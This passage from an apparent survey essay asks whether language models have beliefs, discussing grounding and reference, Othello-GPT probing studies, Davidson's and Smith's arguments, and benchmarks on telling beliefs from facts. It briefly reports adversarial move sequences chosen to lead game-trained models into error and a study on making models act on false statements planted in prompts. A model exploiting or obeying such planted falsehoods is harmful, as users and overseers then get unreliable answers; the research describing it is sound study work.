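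The meaning of "water" is harder to explain through inferences. Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but is made of XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have drawn the same inferences about what they called "water", yet they were talking about different liquids. So inferences alone don't determine what the word refers to. And if every inference counts towards a concept, two people who disagree about anything to do with water have slightly different concepts of it, which makes it difficult to say what they disagree about. Millière and Buckner add that the roles Block described extended from sensory input to behaviour, and a model that only takes in and produces text has neither in any straightforward sense.

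### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990 Stevan Harnad asked whether anyone could learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Looking up one string of characters only leads to more strings. An English speaker might eventually decipher them, because she already knows what languages are used to talk about, but a learner with no first language could keep looking up words for ever without finding out what any of them mean. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that language models face the same difficulty. The models convert words into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, but relating these vectors to other vectors doesn't explain how any of them come to be about anything.

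Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this worry with a thought experiment in 2020. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which, though it has never seen anything on land. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. It manages small talk, but then the other islander says she has built a catapult for coconuts and asks how it works for her friend. Later she asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks. Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail because it doesn't know what a coconut, a bear or a stick is.

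Bender and Koller also make their argument without the octopus. Language models learn from form, that is, from which strings of characters occur with which others. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, which usually concerns things outside language. Form doesn't show what that relation is, so they conclude that a system that learns only from form can't learn meaning, however fluent it becomes.

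Chatbots now discuss unfamiliar gadgets competently, which counts against the story as a prediction about performance. Their training data also contains far more than two islanders' messages, including a great deal written by people who have encountered bears. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a clever enough octopus could form hypotheses about what was producing the signals, as physicists did about atoms. They cite experiments in which Shai and colleagues trained networks on symbols produced by a process with hidden states. The networks' activity came to encode how probable each hidden state was, although those states never appeared in the training data.

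That shows a network can work out the structure of something it never observes. It doesn't rebut the claim about meaning, because on Twin Earth the same structure would belong to a different liquid. Something besides their structure must determine what the octopus's states are about, and the obvious candidate is where the signals came from.

### Borrowed reference

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) describe Luke, who has read one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which credits him with proving arithmetic incomplete. The sentence is false, because Gödel proved this. When Luke repeats it in a text message, he makes a false claim about Peano, whereas ants that happened to trace the same sentence in the sand would not be making a claim about anyone.

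Luke has never met Peano, and his only substantial belief about him fits Gödel better. Luke's word "Peano" still refers to Peano because he got it from people who got it from others, in a chain that leads back to Peano himself. Saul Kripke made this account of names famous. It is a form of externalism, the view that what words refer to depends on facts outside the speaker's head. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) illustrates externalism with someone who says "John is in Paris". Examining only that speaker won't reveal which city "Paris" is about.

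If Luke can borrow a name from one line of text, a language model might do the same. Its training data are words that people have used to talk about things, not the bare forms assumed in the octopus argument. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers, and that a lack of experience is no obstacle. They don't claim to have proved that models' words do refer.

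Kripke also thought that a speaker who picks up a name must intend to use it for whatever its previous users referred to. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that externalism doesn't remove the need for intentions, because someone can intend to refer to a thing while knowing nothing about its nature. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention can't be very sophisticated, since small children refer to things without any thoughts about speech communities. Other philosophers drop the requirement. Steffen Koch argues that models are built to continue existing patterns of use, and that this takes the place of the intention. Jessica Pepp argues that mechanical repetition can be enough.

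Even if Koch or Pepp is right, belief requires more. A photocopy of a biography refers to Shakespeare, but nobody thinks the photocopier has beliefs about him. Lederman and Mahowald use this comparison to defend what they call bibliotechnism, the view that language models are tools for passing on human culture, like libraries or printing presses. On this view, the models' words get their meaning from the words people wrote.

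The view can also account for sentences that nobody has written before, which models often produce. A simple program might take "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and swap in another name, giving "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The result is false and perhaps new, but it is meaningful, because the program took the name from one human text and the structure from another. A program that drew words at random would rarely produce a sentence, and then only by accident, like the ants. Lederman and Mahowald group language models with the name-swapping program because they reliably turn intelligible text into more intelligible text.

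New names are harder to explain as borrowed reference. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person, and state true facts under the new name. It described "Marion Starlight", who took part in the Reign of Terror and was executed when it ended. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had used it for him before, so the model can't have borrowed the reference. In a harder version, a model has to draw a new picture out of keyboard characters, name its parts, and then discuss them.

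A bibliotechnist could look for the missing human intention elsewhere:

- It might come from the people who rated the model's answers in training, but a model without that training could probably play the game too.
- The developers might have intended the output to be meaningful, but then the same model would be meaningless if another team had built it merely to measure the probabilities of sentences.
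- The user might supply it, but a randomly generated prompt could have asked for the same thing.
- Readers might supply it, which Lederman and Mahowald consider the most promising answer, though readers can also understand a sentence that the wind has blown into the sand.

Lederman and Mahowald argue that it is simpler to suppose that the model intended "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. For an interpretationist, the fact that this explains the behaviour well is direct evidence that the model has intentions and beliefs. Anyone who thinks interpretationism might be true should therefore become somewhat more confident that models have beliefs. However, Lederman and Mahowald assumed that models could do the picture task and didn't test it systematically. The argument also gives a representationalist little reason to change her mind, because she would want to know which state inside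 the model stood for Robespierre while it wrote.

### What training selects for

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask the representationalist's question of whether states inside the model have content of their own. They think the information condition is fairly easy to meet. People's interactions with the world have shaped how they write, so patterns in text indirectly carry information about the world.

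Function is the harder part. A model in pretraining succeeds when it predicts the next token. If the text says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, "Sydney" is the right prediction, even though the capital is Canberra. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that posttraining changes this. When people rank a model's answers partly by whether they are true, training favours the inner states that help to produce true answers. Those states acquire the function of getting the world right, and a false answer then counts as a failure by a standard outside language. Inner states can have this function even if they are often inaccurate. A prey animal that bolts at every rustle is usually wrong that a predator is there, but its alarm is still about predators.

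However, raters can only reward what they take to be true, so perhaps training selects for sounding right to raters. The toad raises the same problem, because natural selection favoured both snapping at small, dark, moving things and getting food, which usually went together. When raters check their facts, truth is at least part of why they prefer one answer to another, but when they share a misconception, training favours states that track the misconception. Rewards for working programs are less open to this objection, since whether a program crashes doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of it, but they cover only a small part of the topics in models' output.

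Goldstein and Levinstein think even pretraining can give a model's inner states a suitable function. Selection for an end also favours the means to it, which is how hearts got the function of pumping. If keeping track of where cities are helps a model predict what travellers write, then pretraining favours states that track cities. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think predicting tokens can supply a standard of correctness that involves the world, except perhaps when a prompt sets the model a task that has such a standard. They disagree with Goldstein and Levinstein about whether a state that helps predict text can thereby have the function of tracking what the text is about.

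*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what such grounding achieves if it isn't evidence that a model understands language. Coelho Mollo and Millière say explicitly that they aren't arguing that models have understanding or mental states. If they are right, the dictionary objection fails, and a model has at least some states that could be correct or incorrect about the world. Whether any of those states are beliefs depends on the other conditions.

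### Othello-GPT

The most closely studied case of a network that tracks what its text describes involves the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, and a list of moves doesn't record who owns each square.

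In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data listed the squares played in each game, without the rules or a picture of the board. The model's top choice for the next move was illegal 93% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time afterwards. To rule out memorisation, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy's top choice was illegal only 0.02% of the time.

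They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white from the model's activity alone. The best probes were wrong about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for probes of an untrained network, so the trained model's activity met the information condition.

To test the use condition, they altered the model's internal activity until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour, then compared the model's top predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The model averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both legal moves it missed and illegal moves it included. Its predictions from before the change would have averaged 2.68. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game could reach, with 0.06 errors against 2.59, so the model can't have been relying on memorised positions from its training.

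Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that much simpler probes are enough to read the board. This addresses the worry that the earlier probes, which were small neural networks themselves, had worked out the board on their own. Othello-GPT represents discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Probes that classified squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" were right about up to 99.6% of them. The researchers could also flip a disc in the model's representation by adding a single fixed pattern to its activity, after which the model made 0.10 errors per position.

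They also noticed that from about the middle of the game, the model often computed which moves were legal before it had finished computing the state of the board. By then few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough. Researchers who later analyzed the network's components found many separate rules, each covering a few squares. One rule is that if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. The rule doesn't apply to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board. It is sometimes wrong, and other rules then correct it. Millière and Buckner call this collection a "bag of heuristics".

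There are good reasons to expect training to produce such a collection. A person follows a game by updating the board after each move. Nanda and colleagues point out that a network of this type can't do that, because it would need as many layers as there are moves, up to 60, and Othello-GPT has eight. It has to reconstruct the position from the whole list of moves in a few steps, and many small rules working in parallel can do this. Training also rewards the model only for predicting legal moves, so telling apart two boards that allow the same next moves brings no immediate improvement. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) notes evidence that Othello-GPT's picture of the board is especially fragile in such cases.

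An opponent can exploit a model's weak spots. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026), researchers played against 24 models trained on board games, choosing sequences of moves meant to lead them into error. Against most of the models, at least one of five strategies succeeded almost every time. By contrast, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that Othello-GPT's activity distinguishes legal from illegal moves, and also distinguishes three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, failing to trap a disc, and moving out of turn.

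Despite the local rules, Othello-GPT still has states that carry information about the board, and altering them changes its moves as one would predict. The local rules undermine only the stronger claim that it has grasped Othello as a single system of rules. The experiments can't settle the grounding question, because a computer program generated the games and there was no physical board for the network to be connected to. A list of moves also determines the whole position, whereas no amount of reading settles whether it is raining in Oslo now. Still, training on sequences alone favoured states that track what the sequences describe, because tracking it helped with prediction, and this supports Goldstein and Levinstein on this point.

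### What people know at second hand

Most of what anyone believes about history, atoms or distant countries comes from other people's words. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that most people have never been near enriched uranium but can still have thoughts about it. Putnam said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. Yet he would have been wrong to call an elm a beech, so his word "beech" must have referred to beeches. He explained this by deference, meaning that ordinary speakers use the word for whatever the experts use it for. Requiring personal acquaintance with the subject of every belief would leave people with very few beliefs.

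People blind from birth offer a stricter test, because they have never seen anything. In 2019 Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked 20 such adults and two groups of sighted adults about the appearance of animals. The participants ranked animals by size, for example, and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. Blind and sighted people largely agreed about everything except colour.

This was surprising, because sighted people find colour easiest to put into words. If blind people had learned about animals by remembering remarks such as "elephants are grey", they should have done best on colour. The pattern of their answers suggested that they had instead worked out how an animal looks from its kind and where it lives. An animal's kind is a good guide to whether it has fur or feathers, but a poor guide to its colour.

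In a 2021 follow-up, Kim, Bedny and colleagues found that blind adults were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow, but understood just as well how colour works. Both groups expected two bananas or two stop signs to share a colour, but not two cars. They also gave similar explanations, even for objects the experimenters had made up.

Molly Lewis, Martin Zettersten and Gary Lupyan responded to the 2019 study by showing that the way English texts use animals' names partly predicts people's judgements about the animals' appearance. Kim and her colleagues replied that a text-based model, like a blind person, would still have to infer appearance from such patterns. Both sides accept that language carries a good deal of information about how things look. The studies show that people can have beliefs about how something looks without having seen it. They don't show that someone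 could learn all this from text alone, since the participants had stroked dogs, heard birds and judged the size of things with their hands.

### Must some contact be first-hand?

A critic can therefore demand only that some concepts be learned by perceiving and handling things. People may borrow most of their concepts, but they learn some, such as *heavy*, *warm* and *behind*, in this way, and then use these to make sense of what others tell them. A person who has never seen a catapult, for example, can understand a description of one partly by drawing on the experience of throwing a stone. A model trained only on text has no concepts learned in this way to start from.

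Mandelkern and Linzen test the demand with Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber. He somehow learns to converse through a screen that responds to his brainwaves, which is his only contact with others. When he writes "Get me out of here!", most people would take him to mean it. If they are right, perception isn't necessary for a speaker's words to refer. But Izzy has a human brain, and evolution may have given some of its states functions to do with space and objects before he read a word. A language model has only the functions that its training gave it, so Izzy's case gives less support than it seems to for the claim that a model's words refer. The weaker demand is also more plausible as a condition on understanding than on reference, because Luke can refer to Peano while understanding almost nothing about him.

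Many models now take in images as well as text. Developers train them on pictures with captions, so that a photograph of a cat and the word "cat" produce similar activity. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the objection is fragile, because even if it succeeds against text-only models, it doesn't apply to these. The difference between learning from text and learning from images may also be smaller than it seems. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite work comparing 12 models trained only on text with 14 trained only on images. Simple mappings could translate between activity in the two kinds of model, and larger models were more alike.

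But they deny that images alone solve the problem. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear, feel and do, and a network trained to predict how the recordings continue. The network would connect "apple" with the look, taste and weight of apples. But it would still be learning from records of other people's contact with the world, and predicting the next few seconds of a recording is no more a matter of representing the world accurately than predicting the next word is. On their view, a text-only model whose training rewarded truth could have states about apples, while the network trained on recordings might have none.

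The argument is persuasive against anyone who thinks that adding a camera is enough. It is less persuasive if selecting for a result also selects for whatever helps produce it, because tracking apples would surely help the network predict what happens when someone bites into one.

Robots go beyond recordings, because what they do changes what they sense next. If a robot reaches for a cup that isn't where its inner state places it, its hand closes on nothing, and training can use that failure to correct the states that caused it, without anyone having to judge whether the robot got it right. The nursing robot could have states of this kind. Its camera shows the pills going into the second drawer, and it goes there at noon because of the resulting memory. If the drawer is empty, the memory is wrong, however the developers or the nurses describe it. The grounding objection has very little force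 against such a machine. A critic could still object that the robot has only found an empty drawer, and that a believer must also be able to take the empty drawer as a sign that the world isn't as it had supposed.

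## Must a believer know the difference between its ideas and reality?

When the nursing robot finds the second drawer empty, its software might just delete the record that the pills are there. The nurse also realises that she was wrong. Some philosophers hold that only a creature that can realise it was wrong can think in the full sense of the word. Davidson went further and held that no other creature can believe anything.

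### Smith's coffee cup

Brian Cantwell Smith made the most ambitious demand of this kind in his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. He starts from the view that people have to find ways to make sense of the world as objects with properties, because it doesn't come already sorted that way. Smith calls this registering the world, and thinks that how people do it depends partly on their interests, culture and projects. Lucy Keer (2022), in *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again*, quotes his example of a group of islands. The number of islands depends on how much detail someone wants, since that affects whether a rock sticking out of the sea counts as one.

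No way of representing the world captures everything in it. Smith therefore requires a thinker to be oriented towards the world itself, not only towards its own representations. It must distinguish appearance from reality and give priority to reality when the two conflict.

In *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, an article for Scientific American, Smith writes that if the cup of coffee on his desk seemed to leap two inches into the air, he wouldn't believe it. He would suspect that he had blinked, that someone had jostled the desk, or that he had just drunk something other than coffee. Because cups don't leap, he would treat the appearance as evidence of a mistake and try to find it. He might even have to give up his way of registering the situation and look for a better one.

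A machine could do some of this. A robot's software can discard a camera reading that puts a cup two inches above where it was a moment ago, because cups rarely move like that. But the software may have no way to question the rule it used, and Smith wants a thinker that can question its rules too.

His other example is a computer told to copy a file to the USB stick in a certain slot. Just before it does so, someone swaps the stick for another, and the computer copies the file to the wrong one. A person might not notice the swap either, but a woman who wanted the file on her sister's stick would understand the problem as soon as someone told her about the swap. Smith argues that the computer can't understand the problem, because it can't distinguish a particular stick from whatever is in the slot. Checking the stick's serial number wouldn't give the computer this understanding, because it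 would then be dealing with whatever has that number.

Smith calls what computers do "reckoning." They manipulate representations that people can interpret as being about the world, but they can't check those representations against the world. He contrasts this with judgment, which requires both the abilities he illustrates with the coffee cup and caring about the truth. Mitchell's *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* quotes a passage according to which nothing can take an object to be an object unless it takes itself to be a knower.

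Smith offers these as conditions on judgment and on what he calls genuine intelligence, not on belief. He uses "judgment" partly in its everyday sense, in which people lack it if they don't consider the consequences of what they do, and he treats it as a standard for people to aspire to. People with poor judgment still have beliefs. A reckoning system, as Smith defines it, could also be a believer by Dennett's standard.

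A critic who wants to use Smith's condition against machine belief therefore needs a further premise. The premise might be that believing something means taking it to be true of the world, and that nobody can do this without some idea that the world is distinct from their beliefs about it. The second part is far from obvious, since a dog seems able to believe there is food behind a screen without any idea that it could be mistaken. Davidson argued for something close to this premise.

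### Davidson's argument from surprise

Davidson's *Rational Animals* (1982) discusses a story by Norman Malcolm about a dog that chases a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves and climbs a maple, but the dog misses this and barks up the oak. Malcolm thought we would be right to say the dog believes the cat is in the oak. Davidson asks exactly what the dog believes. The oak is also the oldest tree in sight, so does the dog believe the cat went up the oldest tree in sight? And can it have a belief about a tree at all without many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow and need water?

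Davidson admits that these questions only cast doubt on the dog's beliefs. His main argument starts from a coin that he believes is in his pocket. He empties the pocket, finds no coin, and is surprised. It isn't enough for surprise, he says, that he had the belief and then lost it. He must also be aware of the difference between what he believed and what he has found out, which means believing that his earlier belief was false. The whole argument can be set out as follows:

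1. Anything that has beliefs can be surprised to find that one of them is false.
2. To be surprised in this way is to believe that one's earlier belief was false.
3. Believing this requires the concept of belief.
4. The concept of belief brings with it the idea of objective truth, meaning that a belief is true or false because of how things are, whatever the believer thinks.
5. Only creatures that communicate in language can have the idea of objective truth.
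6. Therefore, only creatures that communicate in language have beliefs.

Davidson supports premise 5 with an analogy. Someone bolted to the ground could tell in which direction an object lay but not how far away it was. If they could move, they could work out the distance by taking sightings from two places, as surveyors do when they triangulate. Davidson thinks a creature gets the idea of an objective world in a similar way, by comparing its own responses to an object with another creature's responses to it.

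Murphy's teaching notes, *Donald Davidson*, illustrate this with two monkeys that scream when they see a lion. In poor light, one of them responds to a lion as if it were a gazelle, which gives the other an example of a mistaken response. A monkey living alone could make the same mistake, and suffer for it, without ever getting the idea of a mistake. Davidson concedes that he can't prove premise 5, but he doesn't know how else anyone could arrive at the idea of objective truth.

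Davidson wasn't arguing against machines in particular, and he declined to say whether anything but their origin prevents computers from being rational. He did discuss a heat-seeking missile, which an observer who didn't know how it worked might say wanted to destroy a plane and believed that turning left would help. Davidson thought the observer could be justified in saying this but would still be wrong. In his view, the missile moves as it does because its builders had such desires and beliefs, and its own behaviour is too limited for it to be a thinker. A chatbot has a much wider range of behaviour and produces language. It is less clear whether it *communicates* in Davidson's sense, because he thought that speakers must share a world and know that they share it. Still, on the face of it, his argument counts more strongly against dogs having beliefs than against chatbots having them.

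### Three abilities

Smith and Davidson each require more than one ability. A robot that remembers pills being in a drawer that is actually empty has a state that is wrong. If it changes its memory when it finds the drawer empty, it can also correct its errors. If it can think that it *was mistaken*, and wonder whether the nurse is still making the same mistake, it has the concept of a belief that may be false.

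Nearly everyone who accepts that beliefs exist agrees that a believer must be capable of error. Plausibly, it must also be able to correct at least some of its errors, because a believer whose state stayed the same whatever happened would hardly be trying to get the world right. The dispute is over whether a believer also needs the concept of belief.

Peter Carruthers, Michael Tye and John Searle all deny that a believer must know the difference between its ideas and reality, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds*. They agree that beliefs must be open to revision but don't think a creature must be aware of revising them. Carruthers explains Davidson's surprise at the missing coin without any belief about a belief. Davidson's brain contains the information that there is a coin in his pocket and then receives the information that there isn't. A mechanism detects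 the conflict without needing the further information that Davidson *believed* there was a coin. His eyes widen, he becomes more alert, and he attends to the empty pocket. For Carruthers, surprise consists in being aware of these changes.

Davidson could reply that Carruthers has described being startled, which Davidson thought could happen to a creature without beliefs. But this reply weakens premise 1. Any believer plausibly must be able to react in some way when the world contradicts what it believes. Davidson was trying to show that every believer must also be able to reflect that its earlier belief was false, which is much less plausible. The argument needs "surprise" to mean the same thing in both premises, but premise 1 seems true if it means the reaction, and premise 2 seems true if it means the reflection. Hans-Johann Glock also finds this argument uncompelling in *Animals, thoughts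 and concepts*, though he thinks some of Davidson's other arguments about animals are instructive.

Davidson's worry still has some merit. He points out that a creature could tell colours and shapes apart, learn new skills and respond to new things as it had to similar ones, all without believing anything. If a believer doesn't need the concept of belief, something else must distinguish it from such a creature. Representationalism and dispositionalism offer other accounts of the difference, and neither requires a believer to think about its own beliefs.

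### Infants and chimpanzees

Adina Roskies compares Davidson's argument with what psychologists have found about creatures without language. Her paper *Davidson on Believers* (2015) describes a 1992 experiment in which Karen Wynn showed five-month-old infants a toy and put it behind a screen. She then put a second toy behind the screen and lowered the screen. Sometimes there were two toys, as there should have been, and sometimes only one. The infants looked longer when there was only one. Researchers have found similar reactions in monkeys and apes.

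Roskies thinks the infants were surprised because what they saw didn't match their representation of two toys, and that they gave priority to what they saw. She thinks this shows a basic grasp of the difference between belief and reality. That may credit the infants with too much, because if Carruthers is right, they could detect the conflict without thinking about their own beliefs. The experiment is better evidence that they notice when the world conflicts with what they expect.

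Davidson could accept this and say that five-month-olds have no beliefs. Toddlers are a harder case for his view. Children of two and three say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and few people doubt that they believe it. But children are about four before they pass the standard tests of whether they understand that a belief can be false. If having the concept of belief means passing those tests, toddlers believe things without having the concept.

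Some psychologists think the standard tests demand too much language and self-control. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon instead measured how long infants looked at events, and concluded that 15-month-olds already expect people to act on false beliefs. Others dispute that interpretation, but Roskies points out that Davidson's argument faces a problem either way. If Onishi and Baillargeon are right, children have the concept of belief before they have much language, which counts against premise 5. If they are wrong, the toddlers are a counterexample to the claim that believers must have the concept.

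He might have meant a less demanding concept, which requires only the ability to attribute some mental states to others. There is evidence that some animals have this ability. In experiments that Brian Hare and colleagues published in 2000, low-ranking chimpanzees went for a piece of food when a dominant rival couldn't see it. They seem to keep track of what others can see, although Roskies finds no compelling evidence that animals attribute beliefs as such. If the less demanding concept is enough, it doesn't require language.

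Premise 5 also has problems. The two monkeys in the story don't need to speak to compare their responses, since each could watch the other. Roskies adds that a creature can't learn that there is an external world by comparing its responses with another creature's, because it would already have to regard the other creature as part of that world.

Donald Weiss imagined a more striking case, an alien "superdog" called Arthur who lives alone and has no language. Arthur puts a strange metal in the fire but can't hammer it into shape. He paces, sits still for a quarter of an hour, then leaps up and builds a much bigger fire. This time he can shape the metal. Davidson agreed that if Arthur was surprised, he had beliefs and could reflect on them, but objected that Weiss's description of Arthur's movements already assumed that Arthur had thoughts. Most people who saw Arthur would probably still conclude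 that he had expected the metal to soften. The argument that he couldn't have expected this rests on a premise that Davidson admitted he couldn't prove, so it seems more reasonable to give up the premise than to deny that Arthur had the expectation.

### Whether language models can tell beliefs from facts

Believers may not need the concept of belief, but a language model that had it would meet Davidson's most disputed condition for having beliefs. A common test for the concept is whether a model can distinguish what someone believes from what is true.

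Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and colleagues designed KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions, for this purpose, and in 2025 they reported how 24 models did on it. In one task, the user says, "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes, even if X is false. In Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), Zou gives the example of a user who believes that people use only 10% of their brains. When asked what fraction the user believes people use, ChatGPT explains that the 10% figure is a myth and doesn't acknowledge the belief. Zou was surprised that models designed to reason before answering were inconsistent too.

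The models did better when the false belief belonged to someone else. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur et al., 2024), an earlier version of the study that covered 15 models, reported 80.7% accuracy on false beliefs in the third person ("James believes that...") and 54.4% in the first person. If the models lacked the concept of a false belief, they should have done badly on both.

Nguyen and Salim (2026) offer an explanation in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*. They asked 10 models the first-person question about 500 true claims and 500 false ones, then repeated the test with 17 other expressions in place of "believe". With "believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points higher on true claims than on false ones. The gap was 50 points with "I vaguely remember that" and 49 with "I am certain that". With "I seriously doubt that", accuracy was 14 points higher on false claims.

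The models may often have answered whether the user was right, when the question was what the user thought. That would explain the reversal, since a user is right to doubt a false claim and wrong to believe one. The models' written reasoning supports this explanation. In a sample of 9,000 answers, about 43% checked whether the claim was true. On false claims, those answers were correct 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest.

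To test whether the checking caused the errors, Nguyen and Salim added an instruction that either required or forbade checking. The table gives the models' average accuracy on false claims.

| Expression | No instruction | Fact-checking required | Fact-checking forbidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "believe", "think", "suppose", "am certain" | 48.3% | 37.2% | 80.7% |
| "vaguely remember" | 33.4% | 25.0% | 62.0% |
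| "am 80% confident" | 57.0% | 36.0% | 81.5% |
| "seriously doubt" | 69.1% | 61.2% | 80.6% |

A one-sentence instruction can't have taught the models what a belief is, so they could already separate the user's belief from the truth of the claim. Accuracy also varied widely between models. With "believe" and no instruction, Gemma 3 27B answered correctly for 97% of the false claims and one of the Qwen 3.5 models for only 33%. When Nguyen and Salim forbade fact-checking, these figures rose to 100% and 96%.

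However, a model can get full marks on this task without understanding belief, because the question repeats the user's own words. A program could compare the two sentences and answer yes whenever they matched. About 17% of the sampled answers did little more than point out the repetition. A score on this task, high or low, is therefore weak evidence about whether a model has the concept of belief.

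### Attributing beliefs and having them

Other tests are harder to pass by matching words. In a false-belief task, a character puts an object in one place, someone moves it while the character is away, and the test-taker must say where the character will look for it. Trott, Taylor and Jones (2026) tested 41 models on such stories in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*. Only 34% of the models were sensitive to what the character knew, and none was sensitive enough to account fully for how people respond. The wording biased people and models in the same way, making both more likely to attribute a false belief to the character when the text stated what he "thinks" than when it stated where he looks.

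Rivière and Jones (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, found that the word "thinks" made models more likely to attribute a false belief to a character even when the character's belief was true. They took this as a sign that the models' performance is fragile. But people show a similar bias, so the bias alone can't show that models lack the concept of belief.

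In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) used a puzzle that G. E. Moore noticed in 1942. It is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though both halves could be true. The usual explanation is that people who assert something present themselves as believing it. Anyone who understands this should also see that the absurdity disappears if the speaker is reading "It is raining" off a worksheet and then adding her own comment.

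The 12 models' answers mostly reflected both points. With reasoning switched on, the models were 53 percentage points more likely to say that the sentence made sense if the speaker was reading aloud, compared with 6 percentage points for an ordinary sentence. But they didn't seem to reach their answers by thinking about the speaker. When her evidence showed that it was raining and she didn't believe it, the models said that she would deny that it was raining. Yet when the researchers gave them Moore's sentence and asked what situation its speaker might be in, they included that same situation. Claude Haiku 5.5 and the Qwen models mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences. Philosophy students also learn it that way, but they could presumably already tell that the sentence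 was odd.

All these experiments concern other people's beliefs. Smith and Davidson were more interested in whether a thinker can regard itself as possibly mistaken, and there is less evidence about that. In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026), researchers put models in a game with teammates and asked what each player knew. The models identified a teammate's false belief 99.7% of the time, but were right about their own knowledge only 61.5% of the time. People usually know their own minds better than other people's. The result suggests that a model can be very good at attributing beliefs to others without meeting Smith's requirement that it take itself to be a knower. But the researchers tested only what the model knew as a player in the game, and a model that has trouble keeping track of a role may still be aware of what it knows about, say, geography.

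None of this settles whether the models have beliefs, since a system could work out what others believe without believing anything itself. The fact-checking errors may even count slightly in favour of machine belief. To reject the claim about the brain, a model must prioritise information that conflicts with what the user has just told it, which is closer to holding a view of its own than agreeing with the user would be.

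It still doesn't show that the model takes its information to be true, because training might have rewarded it for correcting myths. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) raises a similar problem for a model that acts on a false statement about its own situation. We can't tell from its behaviour whether the model believes the statement or is going along with it. If it is going along with the statement while still representing the truth internally, it is distinguishing appearance from reality.

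The evidence also leaves out the strongest current systems. KaBLE's published results date from 2025, Nguyen and Salim tested only open-weight models, and the only closed model Zheng and colleagues tested was Haiku 5.5. We therefore can't assume that all models make these errors, and some in Nguyen and Salim's study hardly did. Nguyen and Salim also didn't ask people the same questions, so we can't tell from their figures whether the models are worse than people at distinguishing a belief from the fact it is about.

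## How well do people keep ideas and reality apart?

Psychologists have documented people confusing ideas with reality for more than a century. Sometimes people fail to correct an error, and keep acting on an idea after learning that it is false. At other times they correct the error at once but don't realise they made one, which suggests a weak grasp of the concept of a false belief. Davidson's requirement that believers have this concept is more disputed than the requirement that they can correct errors, so it matters which ability fails in each experiment.

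### Names, sponges and sweets

In the 1920s the psychologist Jean Piaget asked children how things got their names. Many five- and six-year-olds treated a name as part of the thing, and some thought people had found out what the sun was called by looking at it. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky played a game with children in which they called a dog "cow". One child insisted that a dog with that name must have little horns. The child may just have lost track of the game, since it is hard to give a familiar word a new meaning. But the mistake resembles the ones that worried Smith, because the child drew a conclusion about an animal from its name.

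In 1983, John Flavell and colleagues showed children a sponge that looked like a rock. The children squeezed it, then said what it looked like and what it really was. Many three-year-olds said that it was a sponge and looked like a sponge. Most five-year-olds said that it looked like a rock. The younger children had corrected their first impression as soon as they touched it, but they didn't seem to separate how it looked from what it was.

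Three-year-olds may understand more about the difference between appearance and reality than they can put into words. In 2000, Francine Sapp, Kang Lee and Darwin Muir asked three-year-olds to hand over objects instead of describing them. Most of the children chose a sponge that looked like a rock when the experimenter wanted to wipe up a spill, and also when she wanted something that looked like a rock for a photograph.

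Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the false-belief tests that children pass at about four. In 1983 they told children about a boy called Maxi, whose mother moves his chocolate from one cupboard to another while he is out. None of the three-year-olds consistently said that Maxi would look for it in the first cupboard, compared with 57% of children aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. Henry Wellman and colleagues pooled 178 such studies in 2001 and found that children in many countries improve in much the same way, though not all at the same age.

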